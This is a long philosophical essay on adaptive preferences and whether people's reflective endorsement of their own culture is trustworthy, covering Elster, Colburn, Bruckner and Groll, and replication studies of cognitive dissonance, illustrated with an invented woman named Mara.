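# Adaptive preferences and whether people's endorsement of their own culture can be trusted

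## Why a culture's own members might be poor judges of it

People often come to want what they can get. Philosophers and economists call a preference *adaptive* when a person has it because of what is, or once was, available to them. The standard example is Aesop's *The Fox and The Grapes*, in which a thirsty fox repeatedly fails to reach some grapes, gives up, and says they are surely sour. Jon Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, argued that this is a problem for anyone who judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone bars him from the grapes, because he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he could not have them, so his not wanting them is a strange justification for barring him.

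An invented human case is harder. Mara grew up in a district where families sent their sons to school and kept their daughters at home. No school there would have taken her. Her mother and aunts admired girls who could run a household, and they pitied the one family whose daughter had gone away to study and, they said, come back fit for nothing. Mara is now forty and has daughters of her own. She thinks keeping girls at home is right because she believes that girls who study grow restless, marry late or badly, and never learn the work that other people will depend on them for. She has reconsidered the question more than once and reached the same answer.

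People's approval of their own culture is hard to accept as proof that it is good for them, because they may have learned the standards they judge it by from that same culture. Suppose Mara grew up in a household that taught her school was not for her, and she never wanted to go. If she spent a month in a classroom, she would judge it by standards she learned in that household. The fox in Aesop's fable is in a better position, because he wanted the grapes before he despised them. He still knows what a good grape would be like, so one bite would tell him whether these are sour.

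### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. An *option set* contains the alternatives a person can choose among, or believes they can. People also have preferences about things outside their option set, such as which lottery ticket wins. Adaptation depends on this, since the fox can rank the grapes whether or not he can reach them. Beliefs about options matter too. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns points out that a person may pass up an opportunity because she thinks it is closed to her, or thinks she ought not to take it. If a girls' school opened in Mara's district, an official would count it as one more option for her daughters, but Mara might not.

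Authors disagree about whether "adaptive" also implies that something has gone wrong. Robeyns describes adaptation as a mismatch between how people rate their lives and how those lives are objectively going, which builds a fault into the term. She notes that Elster uses the term only for a process. Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are problematic at all, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

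*Culture* means the beliefs, values and practices that people learn from one another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a similarly broad definition, which includes what people learn from parents, other members of the older generation and peers. People copy selectively. For example, they tend to adopt what the majority around them does, which can create differences between groups and then preserve them.

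To *endorse* a practice is to approve of it, not just to go along with it. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person gives, or would give, after thinking the practice over. Mara's approval qualifies, at least if the standard for "thinking it over" is not very demanding. *Autonomy* is self-government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. Many theories of autonomy require some form of reflective endorsement, which is one reason doubts about reflection so easily lead to doubts about whether a person is in charge of her own life.

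### Why ask the members at all

Mara knows things about the rule that an outsider does not, even if her history makes her seem an odd person to consult. She knows what the days are like, what her mother gained and lost by the arrangement, and what happens to a woman in the district who breaks with it. Economists rely on this kind of knowledge whenever they infer people's welfare from their choices. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend the practice but deny that welfare is the same thing as the satisfaction of preferences, since people act on false beliefs and care about things other than themselves. They claim only that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well.

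Both conditions are doubtful in Mara's case. She may be thinking more of her family's standing than of herself, and her judgment of her own interests is what is in question. Sarch (2015) replied to Hausman and McPherson that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are either reliable enough or the best evidence available. They may be the best evidence even if people judge their own interests poorly.

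Respect is a reason to ask Mara what is good for her, whether or not her answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy distinguishes an ideal that few people, if any, may reach from *basic autonomy*, the modest status of someone who is responsible for what she does, makes up her own mind and can speak for herself. Most adults have basic autonomy, and it is a barrier to unchecked paternalism (other people running someone's life for her own good). Deciding what is good for Mara without hearing from her treats her as a child.

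Outsiders have also judged cultures badly. For about a century, the Canadian government and several churches ran residential schools that took Indigenous children from their families to replace their languages and customs. The schools' designers were confident that the parents could not see what was good for their children. Clark (2007), in *Society against societies*, notes that many people refuse to judge other cultures because they see doing so as similar to imperial and colonial rule, or even as a cause of it. Honest observers make mistakes too, and Robeyns, drawing on the philosopher Serene Khader, warns them against finding adaptive preferences where there are none.

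### The sceptical argument

Against all this stands an argument that makes asking the members look pointless. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The way to judge a culture is by whether its members endorse it on reflection.
2. The members get from that culture both their wants and the standards they use when they reflect.
3. Approval that people would give whether or not a thing is good does not show that it is good.
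4. So the members' endorsement does not show that their culture serves them.

The conclusion that endorsement shows nothing does not depend on the first premise, that endorsement is the only proper test of a culture. But the premise makes the conclusion more serious, because anyone who accepts both has no proper way left to judge cultures. Someone who rejects the premise can still judge them by another measure, such as life expectancy.

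Few people hold the first premise in exactly this form. The political theorist Michael Walzer came closest in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he wrote that a society is just if its members live in a way faithful to their shared understandings. Clark points out that, by this standard, nobody can fault a caste society for falling short of equality. But Walzer's standard depends on what members collectively understand their goods to mean, not on what each would approve of after thinking about it. It also concerns the distribution of goods, and Thomas Scanlon observed in his review of the book ("Local Justice", *London Review of Books*) that Walzer did not deny that some moral principles could apply to a society that doesn't accept them. Walzer later moved towards a limited universalism. Still, many people say something like "it works for them, and who are we to judge?", and the premise fairly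 states what they mean.

Clark objects that the sealed societies Walzer's theory depends on do not exist. People live in overlapping networks of states, markets, churches and languages, and always have. If this is right, it weakens the second premise too. Mara may share a religion with people who educate their daughters, or sell them cloth, and some of the standards she reflects with may have come from them.

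The third premise also does not follow from the second. People can learn their standards from their culture without being bound to approve of it whatever it was like. A medical school shapes its graduates' ambitions and standards, but their approval of hand-washing is still evidence that it works, because the school would probably not have taught it otherwise. The argument succeeds only if Mara's upbringing would have made her approve even of a rule that harmed her.

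Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men wanted women's willing assent as well as their obedience, and "turned the whole force of education" to getting it, so that girls learned from their earliest years to see submission as the ideal of female character. When those who gain from a rule also control the teaching, the people they teach will tend to approve of the rule whether or not it is good for them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum later raised a related worry about people who accept their deprivation.

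The philosopher Bernard Williams turned this thought into a principle about political power, which Aytac (2022) sets out in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*: if a coercive power has itself brought people to accept the justification offered for it, their agreement does not count. Aytac reads this as a point about knowledge more than about morality. A state that indoctrinates its citizens and then cites their agreement is arguing in a circle. The principle gives the third premise some support, but it applies less well to culture. Williams had in mind rulers who impose a belief, and many customs are not imposed by anyone in this way. He also limited the principle to cases in which somebody's power is the *sole* reason a person accepts a claim. Mara has other reasons, such as what she has seen happen to educated girls in her district.

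The strength of Mara's approval as evidence about the rule depends on how much her upbringing influenced that approval. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 95 in 100 women with her upbringing would approve of the rule if it served them well, and that 95 in 100 would also approve if it served them badly. The weight of the evidence depends on the ratio of those two chances. Here the ratio is 1, so her approval is no evidence either way, as in the third premise. If the upbringing were less thorough, and only 60 in 100 would approve of a bad rule, the ratio would be 95/60, or about 1.6, and her approval would be weak evidence that the rule serves such women well.

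On the same figures, an objection is much stronger evidence against a rule than an approval is for it. Forty women in 100 would object to the bad rule and only five to the good one, a ratio of 8, compared with about 1.6 for an approval. Ten independent approvals would multiply to a ratio of nearly 100. But if the ten women took their opinion from one another, as a tendency to conform would suggest, their approvals together may be little stronger as evidence than a single one.

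### Evidence and authority

So far Mara's approval has figured only as information, but it might also carry authority. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes a patient, Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands that the operation has minimal risks and substantial benefits, but he refuses it because he does not think it worth the risk. His doctor may believe he is wrong and try to change his mind, but she may not operate. On Groll's account, Bob's refusal works like an order from the one person entitled to give it, so it excludes the medical considerations from the doctor's deliberation rather than outweighing them.

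As Groll argues, the force of a factual claim depends on how likely it is to be right, but the force of a legitimate demand does not. A person can sensibly think that a demand will do no good and that she still has a reason to comply with it, but she cannot sensibly claim to know that a statement is false and still have a reason to believe it because an expert made it.

Treating people's *endorsement as evidence* means taking their approval of their culture as information about whether it is good for them. Treating *endorsement as authority* means taking that approval as something others must respect, whether or not it is accurate. An official who surveys the women of the district to find out whether the rule has served them is treating their endorsement as evidence, so the sceptical argument applies directly to the survey. Suppose instead that the official comes to Mara's door to enrol her,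 at forty, in a literacy class, and she says no. If her upbringing would have led her to refuse however much good the class might do her, her answer is poor evidence about the class. But that does not entitle the official to force her to attend, just as proof that Bob had misjudged the risks would not entitle his doctor to operate.

The rule that Mara endorses concerns her daughters, while Bob's decision is mainly about his own life. Most of what makes up a culture likewise binds children, neighbours and dissenters along with the people who approve of it. Authority over one's own life does not by itself extend to other people's lives. A community may have some collective right to run its affairs, but that right would need a separate defence, which Bob's case does not provide.

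The sceptical argument can also undermine a person's authority indirectly, by casting doubt on their competence. Groll describes a second patient, Carl, who refuses the same tube but is confused about where he is, does not adequately grasp the risks, and believes in conspiracies about his doctor. Carl's refusal is not binding, but his wishes still count, because forcing surgery on him might do more harm than good and because having a say may itself be part of his life going well. Someone else has to weigh those wishes as one part of what is good for him. If Mara's upbringing has left her more like Carl than like Bob, her refusal is not binding either.

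According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers hold that oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her everyday choices, and some require that an autonomous person form her plans free of constraint by others. That requirement risks reserving autonomy for ways of life that a particular political outlook already approves of. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that most adults have basic autonomy, since other people shape everyone's standards. The usual understanding of basic autonomy allows an exception for people living under oppressive and constricting conditions, and a critic could argue that Mara is one of them. But that would be a claim about her capacity to decide, and her approval of the rule is not enough to establish it.

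## Elster on sour grapes and the unconscious adjustment of wants

The suspicion about Mara is that her circumstances would have led her to approve of the rule even if it harmed her. Turning that suspicion into an argument requires explaining how circumstances could have this effect. Elster gave the best-known explanation in *Sour grapes*, and in a slightly different version published a year earlier, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982).

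Elster criticizes utilitarian theories, which judge an arrangement by how much welfare it gives people, and especially those that measure welfare by whether people get what they want. He asks why wants should settle what is just if, like the fox's indifference to the grapes, they may come from the restriction they are used to justify.

Elster thinks the problem reaches well beyond utilitarianism. He argues that it also affects the philosopher John Rawls's theory, even though Rawls compared people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and liberties, instead of their satisfaction. When one person has more of one primary good and her neighbour has more of another, Rawls needs preferences to judge whose share is better, and sour grapes can affect those preferences too.

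The philosopher Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, finds two complaints about utilitarianism here. The first is that it may give no guidance. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would end up satisfying their wants, so utilitarianism would not favour any policy over another. The second is that its guidance seems wrong, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes however well he copes without them. A determined utilitarian can deny this and say that changing a want to fit the world is as good as changing the world to fit the want. The first complaint is harder to dismiss, since it does not depend on any rival idea of what is good for the fox.

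### How the mechanism works

The fox wants the grapes, but he jumps, fails, and comes to believe that he will never reach them. Elster thinks it is very hard to live with a great many wants that one cannot satisfy. Some process in the fox relieves this strain by making the grapes seem less worth having. Elster suggests it may be what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people ease the discomfort of conflicting attitudes by changing one of them. The fox neither decides to think less of the grapes nor notices himself doing so. Afterwards he no longer wants them, and if anyone asks why, he will cite their taste rather than his failure to reach them.

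Elster calls the force behind this change a *drive*, to distinguish it from a desire that the fox could recognise and act on. The fox's belief that the grapes are out of reach triggers the drive, so a fox who was wrong about that would adapt in the same way.

Mara does not fit this story very well. Elster means his term to cover preferences that people form under constraint as well as those they change. But people can only relieve the strain of a frustrated want by giving it up if they had the want to begin with, and Mara never wanted to go to school. The story would fit a cousin of hers who longed to go at nine and by twelve thought schoolgirls ridiculous. If most women in the district are like Mara and few are like the cousin, sour grapes explains only a little of their approval, and the rest comes from something that shaped their preferences before they had any want to frustrate.

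### Processes that look similar

Elster spends much of his argument separating sour grapes from other ways in which wants and possibilities can come to match. Learning by experience is the hardest to separate. In an example he takes from Amartya Sen, a farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the country. Moving him to the city would seem to reduce his welfare. Sen remarked that his reluctance might not last, since people's tastes in places and ways of life mostly come from what they have already experienced. If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself.

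Elster proposes to tell these apart by sending the labourer home. If he only got used to the city, he will get used to the country again, but if he learned something, moving back will not by itself undo his new preference. The test is rough, as Elster admits, because addiction can also be irreversible and because someone who has learned one thing may later learn another that changes his mind back. Still, it can be applied to cultures. Suppose Mara spent some years in a town where girls study and came to approve of it. If she kept her new opinion after returning to the district, that would suggest she had learned something, whereas if her opinion changed with every move, that would suggest she adopts the views of wherever she lives.

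In that case her preferences would be useless to an *ordinal* utilitarian, who works only with people's rankings of their options, because she would rank each place first while she was in it. A *cardinal* utilitarian, who thinks that amounts of satisfaction can be compared and added up, can still ask whether Mara is more satisfied in the district with district tastes than in the town with town tastes. Elster thinks the cardinal approach has a worse problem, which he illustrates with the Industrial Revolution.

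If preferences become trustworthy through learning, a government might let everyone try the alternatives. Elster considers rearing people in the countryside every second year, so that their eventual choice would be well informed. He thinks they would also have "less substance as persons", and gives Bernard Williams much of the credit for this observation. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix adapted preferences by adding experience, since part of what makes Mara's opinion hers is that she has lived only one life.

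*Precommitment* means deliberately removing some of one's own options. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so he cannot steer towards the sirens. Here the preference produces the restriction, the reverse of what happens with sour grapes. Elster's everyday example is marriage. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, and others refuse to marry to be sure they are not staying in love merely because leaving has become difficult. Both have a point, and he doubts that any arrangement can guard against both dangers. A person who restricts her options for good reasons may later keep her preference only because of the restriction.

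Manipulation by other people can also leave someone wanting only the little he can get. A landowner might, for example, pay a preacher to tell the tenants that wanting land is sinful. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the supreme exercise of power may be to give people the desires one wants them to have. Elster replies that this leaves open whether rulers produce contentment on purpose or just benefit from it. Following Paul Veyne, a historian who studied authority in the ancient world, he thinks rulers can induce such attitudes only when they are not trying to. In his view, the subjects' contentment is convenient for the rulers but exists because the subjects would find frustration unbearable. He writes that "the oppressed may spontaneously invent an ideology justifying their oppression" without having invented the oppression itself.

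Elster's view conflicts with Mill's account of girls' education, in which men set out to teach submission and largely succeeded. Elster's doubt is more convincing about adults than about children. A ruler who orders adult subjects to love him will probably get obedience at best, but parents and teachers regularly pass on likes and dislikes on purpose, and children often keep them.

People can also change their belief about an option instead of their desire for it. As Holton observes, Aesop's fox strictly illustrates a mistake about grapes, since he says they are sour when they are not. If he had instead stopped wanting them while knowing they were sweet, he would have made no mistake. This difference affects how others can help. A doctor could correct Mara's cousin if she thinks schoolgirls fall ill from reading, but if she knows what school is like and no longer wants to go, no fact about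 schools will restore that desire.

Some people want things because they cannot have them. Elster calls such wants *counteradaptive*, and his example is someone who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Elster treats this as the exact opposite of sour grapes. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that the two cases do not match. The fox's preference depends on what he can get. The traveller can go to either city at any time, so his options never change, and his preference depends only on where he is. Mongin says a better opposite is the person who thinks the grass is greener on the other side of the fence because the fence keeps him from it.

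The same distinction applies to Mara. Her preference depends on her situation if she approves of keeping girls at home because she has lived that way herself, and on her options if she approves because no school would have taken her. Opening a school would change her options but not, at first, her situation. A reformer who expected a new school to change her preference would therefore be assuming that it had depended on her options.

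### Character planning

A runner whose knee gives out may decide to learn to like swimming, and work at it until he does. This is *character planning*, deliberately reshaping one's wants to fit what is possible. Elster associates it with Stoic and Buddhist philosophy and has no objection to it. Like the fox, the runner ends up wanting something he can have. But he knows that he was frustrated and why, and he acts on a *second-order desire*, a desire about which desires to have. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, quoted in an epigraph in *Sour grapes*, wrote that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire rather than through an illusion about the grapes.

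In the preface to *Sour grapes*, Elster withdraws some of his earlier enthusiasm for character planning and says that there is hubris in thinking one can be the master of one's soul. Some states of mind become harder to reach when a person aims at them. Stendhal, for example, wanted to be natural, but a person cannot become natural by trying.

According to Elster, planned and unplanned changes may also end differently. The planner can try to match his wants exactly to his possibilities, but the sour-grapes mechanism tends to overshoot, making people meeker than their situation requires. A tenant who can never own an estate might stop wanting any land, even the field he could have afforded. This is the most worrying of Elster's claims in practice, because a person who overshot, unlike one who adapted exactly, would leave some of her options unused, and an official would see little demand and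 conclude that she had enough.

Elster offers this claim as an observation, without a test. Mongin says Elster came close to something testable, since only unplanned changes should overshoot, but thinks real cases will often mix planned and unplanned change. Mongin's example is a soldier who asks to go to the front. The soldier may just want to put himself where he has to fight, or he may hope that fighting will make him braver. In the second case he is planning his character, but through a process he cannot control. If he ends up indifferent to danger and pain, his excess is not evidence for or against Elster's claim.

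Elster adds that sour grapes usually lowers a person's estimation of the option she cannot have, while planning aims to raise her estimation of the option she can have. Mongin finds this accurate but hard to express in ordinary utility theory. Suppose the gap between school and home in the cousin's estimation shrinks from ten points to two. School may have fallen by eight points, or home may have risen by eight. The theory represents only how options compare with one another, so it represents both cases the same way. Someone watching the cousin's choices could not tell the cases apart, though they would feel quite different to her.

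### Freedom and the Industrial Revolution

Elster connects sour grapes to a dispute about what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin had noticed that if being free means meeting no obstacle to what one wants, a person can become free by wanting less, and a contented slave may be freer than a restless citizen. Counting all of a person's options, wanted or not, avoids that result, but then a thousand options nobody cares about make people much freer. Elster counts the things a person is free to do and also wants *autonomously* to do, so the slave's contentment adds nothing to his freedom if slavery produced it. This requires a way to recognise an autonomous want.

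Mongin discusses two criteria that Elster suggests. The first is that people who most want something they cannot have are probably autonomous, since they have evidently not limited their wants to what is available. The second, which Elster suggests tentatively, is that a change in what is available should not reverse a strict preference. If a woman preferred home to school while the school was closed, she should not prefer school to home merely because the school opens. The criterion does allow her to become indifferent between the two.

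The Industrial Revolution is Elster's main example of how autonomy and satisfaction can come apart. He compares the society before it, the industrial society that people actually got, and a fairer industrial society that they did not get. Once people could imagine the fairer society, they thought less of the one they had. Some made-up scores show the effect:

| | Old society | Actual industrial society | Fairer industrial society |
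|---|---|---|---|
| Scores people gave before | 6 | 4 | – |
| Scores people gave afterwards | 3 | 5 | 9 |

A utilitarian who compares people's satisfaction before and after the change will see a fall from 6 to 5 and call it a loss. But the people living afterwards would not go back, because they rate the old society at only 3. Elster suggests that they had become more autonomous, because they now wanted something beyond what they had. On this view, a rise in complaints can be a sign that people's wants are their own, even though it would show up in a satisfaction survey as a decline.

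Mongin objects that the two criteria conflict in this case. People afterwards want most what they cannot have, which suggests autonomy, but they have also reversed their ranking of the old society and the industrial one, which the other criterion forbids. He is also uneasy about some of the scores. The 4 is meaningful only if people before the Industrial Revolution had a premonition of the society to come, and the 9 only if people afterwards could judge a society that nobody had lived in. Mongin allows that Elster may be right about the 9 in this instance but sees no general rule for when such judgments mean anything. Comparing the 6 with the 5 at least relies only on people's opinions of the life they are living.

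The same difficulty applies to Mara. To find out whether she has adapted, we would want to know how she ranks the life she did not have, but she is in a poor position to rank it.

### Colburn's criticism

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), the philosopher Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that sour grapes damages autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. Colburn points out that Elster tries several definitions of autonomy, rejects them all, and settles for calling it "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that bad mechanisms produced. This definition is circular, because identifying the bad mechanisms requires already knowing what autonomy is.

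Elster has trouble explaining why the fox's change of heart is worse than the runner's. Both wanted something, found they could not have it, and came to want something else. Colburn finds three ways of distinguishing the two cases in Elster's work and argues that each draws the line in a different place.

In one passage, Elster contrasts sour grapes, which he calls a "purely causal process", with the conscious strategies people use to shape their character. But the runner's decision to learn to like swimming presumably had causes too, and it changed what he wanted. Unless planning is exempt from cause and effect, being caused does not distinguish his change in wants from the fox's.

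Elsewhere Elster says the difference is that the fox adapts unconsciously. Colburn replies that people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Nobody plans to become hungry before lunch or trains themselves to want sleep at night. If we condemned wants because they formed unconsciously, we would have to condemn nearly everything people want.

Elster also says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while higher-order preferences shape the runner's. This distinction looks more promising, because some influential theories hold that people are autonomous when their higher-order preferences endorse their ordinary ones. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife brought up to be obedient. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient preferences. If her wish to be obedient wins, her higher-order preference has shaped her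 ordinary one, and Elster would have to call this character planning. But that wish may itself be an adaptation to a society with no place for independent women. She may also suppress her dislike of washing the dishes without noticing, so a change that starts from a higher-order preference need not be conscious.

### Covert influence

Colburn's repair starts by defining a person as autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives in accordance with that decision. To decide for herself, she has to meet two conditions. The *endorsement* condition is that she judges her values to be worth pursuing, or would if she thought about them. Colburn imagines a gifted pianist who becomes a geneticist and works on curing cancer. She has never weighed the two careers, but she could explain her choice if asked. The *independence* condition is that a person's thinking is free of influences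 that would stop it from being her own.

Everyone is under some influence, so the independence condition needs an account of which influences do harm. Colburn gives a partial one, on which an influence is *covert* when it explains a person's commitment but could not do so if she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. In the interval people want ice cream because of the frames, but each of them thinks it is because ice cream is nice. If the cinema told them, some would find their own reasons for wanting it, and others would disown the desire and feel it as an unwanted craving. Colburn says that in neither case would the frames alone still explain a desire that they sincerely held as their own.

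The case comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, who thinks much ordinary advertising works in a similar way. Advertisers might sell cosmetics by associating them with adventure, but few people would buy them if the advertisers asked customers whether they had a sense of adventure and then told them to use this lipstick.

On Colburn's account, sour grapes is always covert. The fox thinks he has stopped wanting the grapes because they are sour, and he could not go on thinking that if he saw that he calls them sour only because they are out of reach. Character planning is never covert, because the planner knows what he is doing and why. Hunger has unconscious origins but is not covert, since a person can know exactly why she is hungry and be just as hungry. Colburn allows that a planner might use covert means, for instance by hiring an expert to change his tastes without his noticing, as long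 as the decision to do so was not itself covert.

Colburn's definition is clearer than anything in Elster, but it depends on there being a single explanation to hide. Suppose Mara is completely open with her younger daughter while bringing her up. She tells her that girls belong at home, gives her reasons, mentions that other districts disagree, and adds that she is passing on what her own mother taught her. At thirty, the daughter approves of the rule. When asked why, she says that she has seen what happens to girls who study and also, cheerfully, that her mother brought her up to think so. Her upbringing explains her approval, and she is fully aware of this, so by Colburn's definition its influence is not covert, however strong it was.

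Someone could trace the daughter's approval further back. Perhaps the women of the district first came to look down on schooling because no school would admit them, and then handed the opinion down. The daughter would not give that exclusion as a reason for girls to stay at home. If it explains her approval, the influence looks covert, even though nobody hid anything from her, just as nobody deceived the fox. Whether the influence counts as covert therefore depends on whether the explanation stops at her mother or goes back to the schools' refusal to admit girls, and Colburn's definition does not settle where it should stop.

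Finding no covert influence on the daughter would not establish that she is independent, since Colburn claims only that such influence takes independence away. The openness of her upbringing would not make her approval better evidence about the rule, either. If she would have approved of a harmful rule just as readily, knowing how she came to approve does not make her approval informative. Colburn's test bears more on whether her commitments are her own, and so on her authority over her own life.

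### Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, the philosopher Donald Bruckner (2011) doubts that covert influence is a defect and argues that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed in this way. He notes, among other things, that Colburn does not separate what causes a preference from what sustains it. When a filmgoer learns about the hidden frames and still wants the ice cream, her discovery can change only what sustains the desire, not the fact that the frames started it. Bruckner discusses adding a *repudiation* condition, under which the hidden cause would count against her desire only if she would disown the desire when she learned of that cause, and he sees signs that Colburn would welcome this.

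The condition fits a broader defence that Bruckner had made earlier. He argued that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth acting on. People's wants constantly respond to their past choices and to the options open to them. A man who could not afford to train as a vet, became a gardener and now loves gardening has an adaptive preference in this broad sense, and it would be odd to tell him that he has no good reason to garden. Bruckner therefore presumes that an adaptive preference is rational and uses the person's own appraisal of it to identify exceptions. After his exchange with Colburn, Bruckner said he would be more explicit that the person must reflect on how the preference arose as well as on what it is a preference for.

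Mara's cousin shows why the addition matters. If someone asks her only whether she wants to go to school, she says, sincerely, that schoolgirls are ridiculous. If they ask her to remember that she cried to go when she was nine, and that she changed her mind in the year her father told her to stop asking, she might fall silent, or she might say that this is true and she is glad it turned out as it did. On Bruckner's view, only falling silent would give her a reason to distrust the preference. His approach has the advantage over Elster's and Colburn's that nobody has to overrule her based on a theory about her unconscious.

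It also depends heavily on what counts as reflection. Bruckner concedes that some reflection is not good enough, since people can thoughtfully endorse irrational things, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He leaves the standard open between those extremes. The hardest cases for him are the ones Elster describes as overshooting, in which someone gives up more than she had to. She may examine her small wants, learn exactly how they became so small, and approve of them. Bruckner resists the critic's judgment that she is wasting her life, because he does not think her talents or potential determine what she has reason to want. If he is right, it is rational for her to go on living as she does, although she might have been happier with more.

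## Experiments on whether people come to want what they can get

Elster described how the fox's change of heart might work but ran no experiments on it. He drew on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which had already inspired many experiments. If people ease the discomfort of conflicting attitudes by changing one of them, they should want something less after an experimenter puts it out of their reach or gets them to give it up. Psychologists have tested this prediction with art prints, essays, test scores and elections. Nobody can assign children at random to cultures, so each of these experiments reproduces only part of what may have happened to Mara.

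### Preferring what one has chosen

The oldest design is the *free-choice* experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate or rank a set of goods, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. On average, the good they chose moves up and the one they turned down moves down. The usual explanation was dissonance, meaning that people feel uneasy about the attractions of the good they turned down, so they start to think less of it.

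Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment could show this shift even if everyone's preferences stayed fixed. A ranking is a slightly unreliable record of what a person likes, and her choice is another record. If she ranks print A above print B and then picks B, she probably never liked A much more than B, and a fresh ranking will tend to correct the first one. The standard analysis counts that correction as a change in preference.

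Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people all rank print A two places above print B. Seventy-five of them really prefer A by three places. The other 25 really prefer B by one place and put the two in the wrong order the first time. Everyone chooses the print she really prefers, then ranks the prints again, this time accurately.

| | First ranking | Choice | Second ranking | Gain for the chosen print |
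|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 people | A ahead by 2 | A | A ahead by 3 | 1 place |
| 25 people | A ahead by 2 | B | B ahead by 1 | 3 places |

The chosen print gains 1.5 places on average, although all 100 people like exactly what they liked at the start.

Chen and Risen tested whether this happens in practice by varying when people made their choice. They had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before doing the second ranking, and the chosen print gained 2.20 places. The other half made the same choice after the second ranking. The print they later chose had already gained 1.75 places, before they knew they would be asked to choose. The difference between the two groups was well within chance.

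The same mistake affected a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The children picked one of two things they had rated equally, and then chose between the one they had rejected and a third they had rated the same. They took the rejected one 37% of the time. A child whose tastes never changed would take it about 33% of the time, not 50%. This is because only three of the six ways to rank three things fit the child's first choice, and only one of those three puts the rejected thing above the third. The result therefore doesn't show that rejecting something put the children off it.

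Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed preferences will produce a shift. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) showed that the proof is incorrect, though its result holds in a particular case. The example in the table assumes that A stays two places ahead on average. If people's first rankings exaggerated A's lead, A would tend to slip back, and the apparent shift would shrink. But the experiment with the delayed choice shows that the problem is real without depending on the proof.

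Choosing may still have an effect. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen guaranteed 100 students the print they chose, to give them more reason to justify the choice. The chosen print gained 1.94 places when the choice came first and 0.94 when the choice came last. That difference of one place, about 0.38 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

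Other researchers then adopted such controls, although Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that uncorrected studies were still appearing. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40, with no sign that journals had published only the successes. This is almost exactly what Chen and Risen's second experiment had suggested. The cause is less settled. Lee and Holyoak (2024), for example, class the effect as a kind of *coherence shift*, in which people's evaluations change to fit together better.

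Choosing does seem to change what people want, but not by much. A shift of one place in fifteen could decide between two prints that someone likes almost equally. It is much smaller than the change in Mara's cousin, who longed for school at nine and found schoolgirls ridiculous at twelve, though small shifts might add up over years in a way that a single session cannot reveal. The people in these experiments also had a choice, which makes them more like Bruckner's gardener, who grew to love the work he had taken up, than like Mara, who never had the option of school.

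### Arguing for what one opposes

A second design, the *induced-compliance* experiment, is closer to living under a rule. People argue for something they oppose, and the experimenter checks whether they oppose it less afterwards. According to the standard version of dissonance theory, they should change their minds more if they felt free to refuse, because people who were only following orders can explain their behaviour by the orders.

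Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter simply told some of them to write and reminded others that they could decline. A third group wrote about something else. Afterwards everyone rated the fee rise on a nine-point scale, where a higher number meant more support:

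| | Average support |
|---|---|
| Wrote for the rise, free to decline | 2.60 |
| Wrote for the rise, told to do so | 2.66 |
| Wrote about something else | 2.14 |

Freedom to refuse made no difference (*d* = –0.03). The original experiment, by Croyle and Cooper in 1983, had ten people in each group and found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40). Writing the arguments mattered somewhat (*d* = 0.26), though the students who wrote them remained firmly against paying more.

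The results also seem to conflict with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Students who argued for the fee rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But among those who wrote freely, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the rise afterwards. This is not decisive, since students who had come to favour the rise may have remembered less discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues say that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. In *When replication fails* (2024), the replication team replied to critics that the failure does not refute dissonance theory as a whole.

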